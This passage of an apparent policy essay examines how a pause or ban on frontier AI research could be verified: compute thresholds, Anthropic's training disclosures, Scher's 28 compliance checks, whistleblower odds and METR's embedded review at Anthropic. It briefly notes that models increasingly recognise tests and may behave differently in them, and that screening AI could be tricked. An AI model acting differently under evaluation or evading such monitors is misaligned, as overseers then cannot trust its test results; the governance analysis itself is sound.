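All these projections assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on the size of the run. If these methods help mainly at large scale, the compute requirement falls more slowly for the small clusters that worry verifiers most.

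### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. Many took considerably less. This news came when Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on December 4, 2026, and it matters more for verification than the losses do.

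机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, gives Kaplan's view that, because algorithms have improved so quickly, the compute in one training run is now a poor guide to what the model can do. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing restricted the speed of its research.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that threshold could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

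Lowering a reporting threshold is easy, since a law-abiding company knows how much compute it uses, but finding a company or state that doesn't report is harder. For example, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 8,800 H100s over 100 days, slightly fewer than a satellite search can reliably find. A verifier who watched only the very largest clusters could therefore miss a run like those that produced some of this year's leading models.

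backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The post uses *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, as its example. By backslashN's account, the plan lets developers publish better algorithms because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under monitoring. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication helps violators too. Another commenter concluded that a pause under the plan couldn't last as long as its designers hoped.

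Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. These are guesses about figures that Anthropic keeps secret. If they are right, training a copy of Fable 5.0 in secret would be detectable today, but sixfold algorithmic progress would bring the compute needed below the satellite limit by next summer.

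### Why research still needs so many chips

Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports this. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so even half of the $8.9 billion would pay for more than 30 of them. Much of the research budget evidently goes to work other than the final training of released models, such as experiments, synthetic data and abandoned attempts. Spending is also growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million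 for all of 2023.

A violator who wants to overtake everyone else would need to repeat some of this research, so the reply is reassuring about that case. It is less reassuring about a violator who wants to copy a known method, because someone else has already run the experiments.

Even developing new methods doesn't always take many chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret project would need bigger clusters to learn which of its ideas work at scale. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much a shortage of compute slows their research.

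The verifier also can't focus only on the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. As better algorithms lower the compute needed to train a dangerous model, more of the remaining data centers become large enough to train one.

### The case for restricting research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training, so that better algorithms and data can't make up for a limit on compute. Barnett expects governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments couldn't easily make up for starting these restrictions late, because they can't withdraw a method that researchers already know.

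A second argument is that AI could advance faster once the pause ends. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that a limit on pretraining loss could create an "overhang" of improvements that companies have discovered but are not allowed to use. A spy could steal these improvements, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. A FLOP limit has the same problem, and under it companies could also use the new methods immediately in legal runs. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit without research restrictions would be worth having, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards.

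Scher informally estimates that if frontier AI research became a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, a fall to 10% of the effort would reduce progress from sixfold a year to about 1.2-fold, and the compute needed for a given capability would take 26 years to fall a hundredfold instead of 2.6. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since the researchers who continued would be the most determined ones and AI could do some of the work. Parshall assumes a smaller slowdown, with progress of 1.5-fold a year.

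The most basic objection is that nobody has clearly defined the forbidden research. Scher leaves the question open. Dean and Larsen, who need a similar definition for their compute accounts, admit that a precise one is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Counting safety work as capabilities work whenever it serves both may be tolerable in a budget, where the company can still do some of it, but in a criminal law it could stop research that makes AI safer.

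The checks also face serious objections on grounds of liberty. Scher warns that a government could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even a well-meaning government could do a lot of damage by implementing them badly. Barnett notes that researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections. A country that keeps rivals out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of its classified research programs too.

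### Scher's 28 checks

Scher's paper, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A project may need few people and few chips |
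| Monitoring declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance review of research plans | The verifier has to know about the organization |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of inference, lists of approved models | They cover only chips under monitoring |
| Keeping methods and models from spreading | 3 | Better security for weights, algorithms and data | They give no continuing evidence that secret work has stopped |

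Five of the 28 prevent violations rather than detect them. They include the whole last row and leaders' public statements that secret AI work is a serious offense.

Reviewing the code run on declared chips could also obstruct secret projects. A violator might develop a new training method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. If inspectors check the code of every large training run there for unfamiliar methods, the violator can't use the method without exposing it. The review could be automated so that no human inspector reads the code. It wouldn't stop a violator whose hidden cluster is large enough to use the method without the monitored one.

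Monitoring inference would address AI that does research. Classifiers would scan users' requests and the model's answers, and flag work on improving AI. Companies already screen for dangerous requests this way, so adding one more category would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything would be much harder, and users could disguise their requests.

Scher judges that the hardest problem is where the research takes place, more than its subject. Work in a secret data center escapes every check on declared organizations and chips. Such a project currently needs rare human experts as well as compute, but once AI can do the research, it will need only compute. Thousands of copies of a model could then develop ideas and write the experiments in one building, with no need to recruit staff who might reveal the project.

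### Whistleblowers, interviews and warrants

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. If each of n people who know about a project has an independent probability p of reporting it, then

**chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of exposing it, a project known to 100 people has an 87% chance of exposure, while one known to 10 people has an 18% chance. The assumption of independence is generous to the verifier, because a state would choose loyal people and punish the first who talked. But the formula shows how much less likely exposure becomes when AI replaces most of a research team.

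Governments can raise p with money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which Rahman also recommends as a model, has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which matters more than money to someone in an authoritarian state. A head of state could also order officials to report secret AI projects even if a superior had approved them. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

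Inspectors would regularly interview leading researchers about what they had worked on since the restrictions began, rather than wait for somebody to volunteer information. Perhaps an official from the researcher's own country would be present to prevent abuse, but this might make honest answers dangerous, so the parties would also need a confidential channel. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher would use lie detector results only as a reason to investigate further, since scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening.

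If an interview or a tip raised suspicion, inspectors could seek a warrant to search offices and computers. Such a search is more useful than looking for traces of a finished computation, because research leaves notes and records of experiments. Scher suggests requiring approval from an international judge accepted by the host country. That would protect against inspectors using searches to look for trade secrets, but the host country could block every search by delaying the judge's appointment.

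### Inspecting a whole company

Inspectors enforcing a research ban would learn little from checking one training run at a company that conducts thousands of small experiments. They would have to examine the whole laboratory: its code, staff, records, research plans and unreleased models. Scher would station full-time auditors at the most important companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. AI tools would screen all code and experiment logs, and inspectors could ask for meeting notes or compare the company's records with its products.

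The screening tools could protect secrets by reporting only possible violations. Inspectors would then need evidence that the tool had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI inside it. A company could also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that it was doing no forbidden research. This costs almost nothing, but Scher doesn't expect it to work against a highly competent violator.

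If tests of a company's finished models show an improvement during a pause that its declared work can't explain, somebody has probably found a better method. Inspectors have to test unreleased models to detect this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in November that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Fable 5.2. Outsiders who tested only Fable would have missed a gain larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Even with good access, the results are somewhat uncertain, because models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them.

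Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would also monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心.

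These measurements would be more useful for verifying a limit on the speed of research than a full ban. They could show that less compute was going to capabilities work, but a single important idea might need only a negligible share of that compute.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has carried out the best trial of such access so far. Between mid-August and late October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. The data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and the scores of internal models, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI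 in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That estimate is precise enough for a public warning, but an inspector enforcing a rule that progress must not exceed 1.5 times the old rate couldn't have used it to tell whether Anthropic was complying.

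METR's access revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public statements had obscured. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2. In a confidential version that METR was allowed to read, the company called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

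METR was also free to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the company's February report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

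The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though it gives no exact share. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

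That motive is reasonable, and it would cause more trouble in a pause. To enforce a research ban, inspectors have to understand a company's newest methods, the secrets rivals most want. Guards can stop an inspector from leaving with a drive full of weights, but a training method may be short enough to memorize. Companies might accept this risk with inspectors of their own nationality who are barred from working for competitors, but American and Chinese companies would be very unlikely to accept it with inspectors from each other's countries.

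METR's visit also depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, and it involved about half a person-year of work on one question. Anthropic was breaking no rule by moving fast, but a company hiding forbidden research would choose carefully what to show and which staff to offer for interviews. Embedded evaluators would need to stay permanently, with the right to pick their own samples, speak to staff in private and report any refusal.

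Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic. The US government could then judge the missing evidence itself, but the Chinese government would still have to trust METR's account of it.
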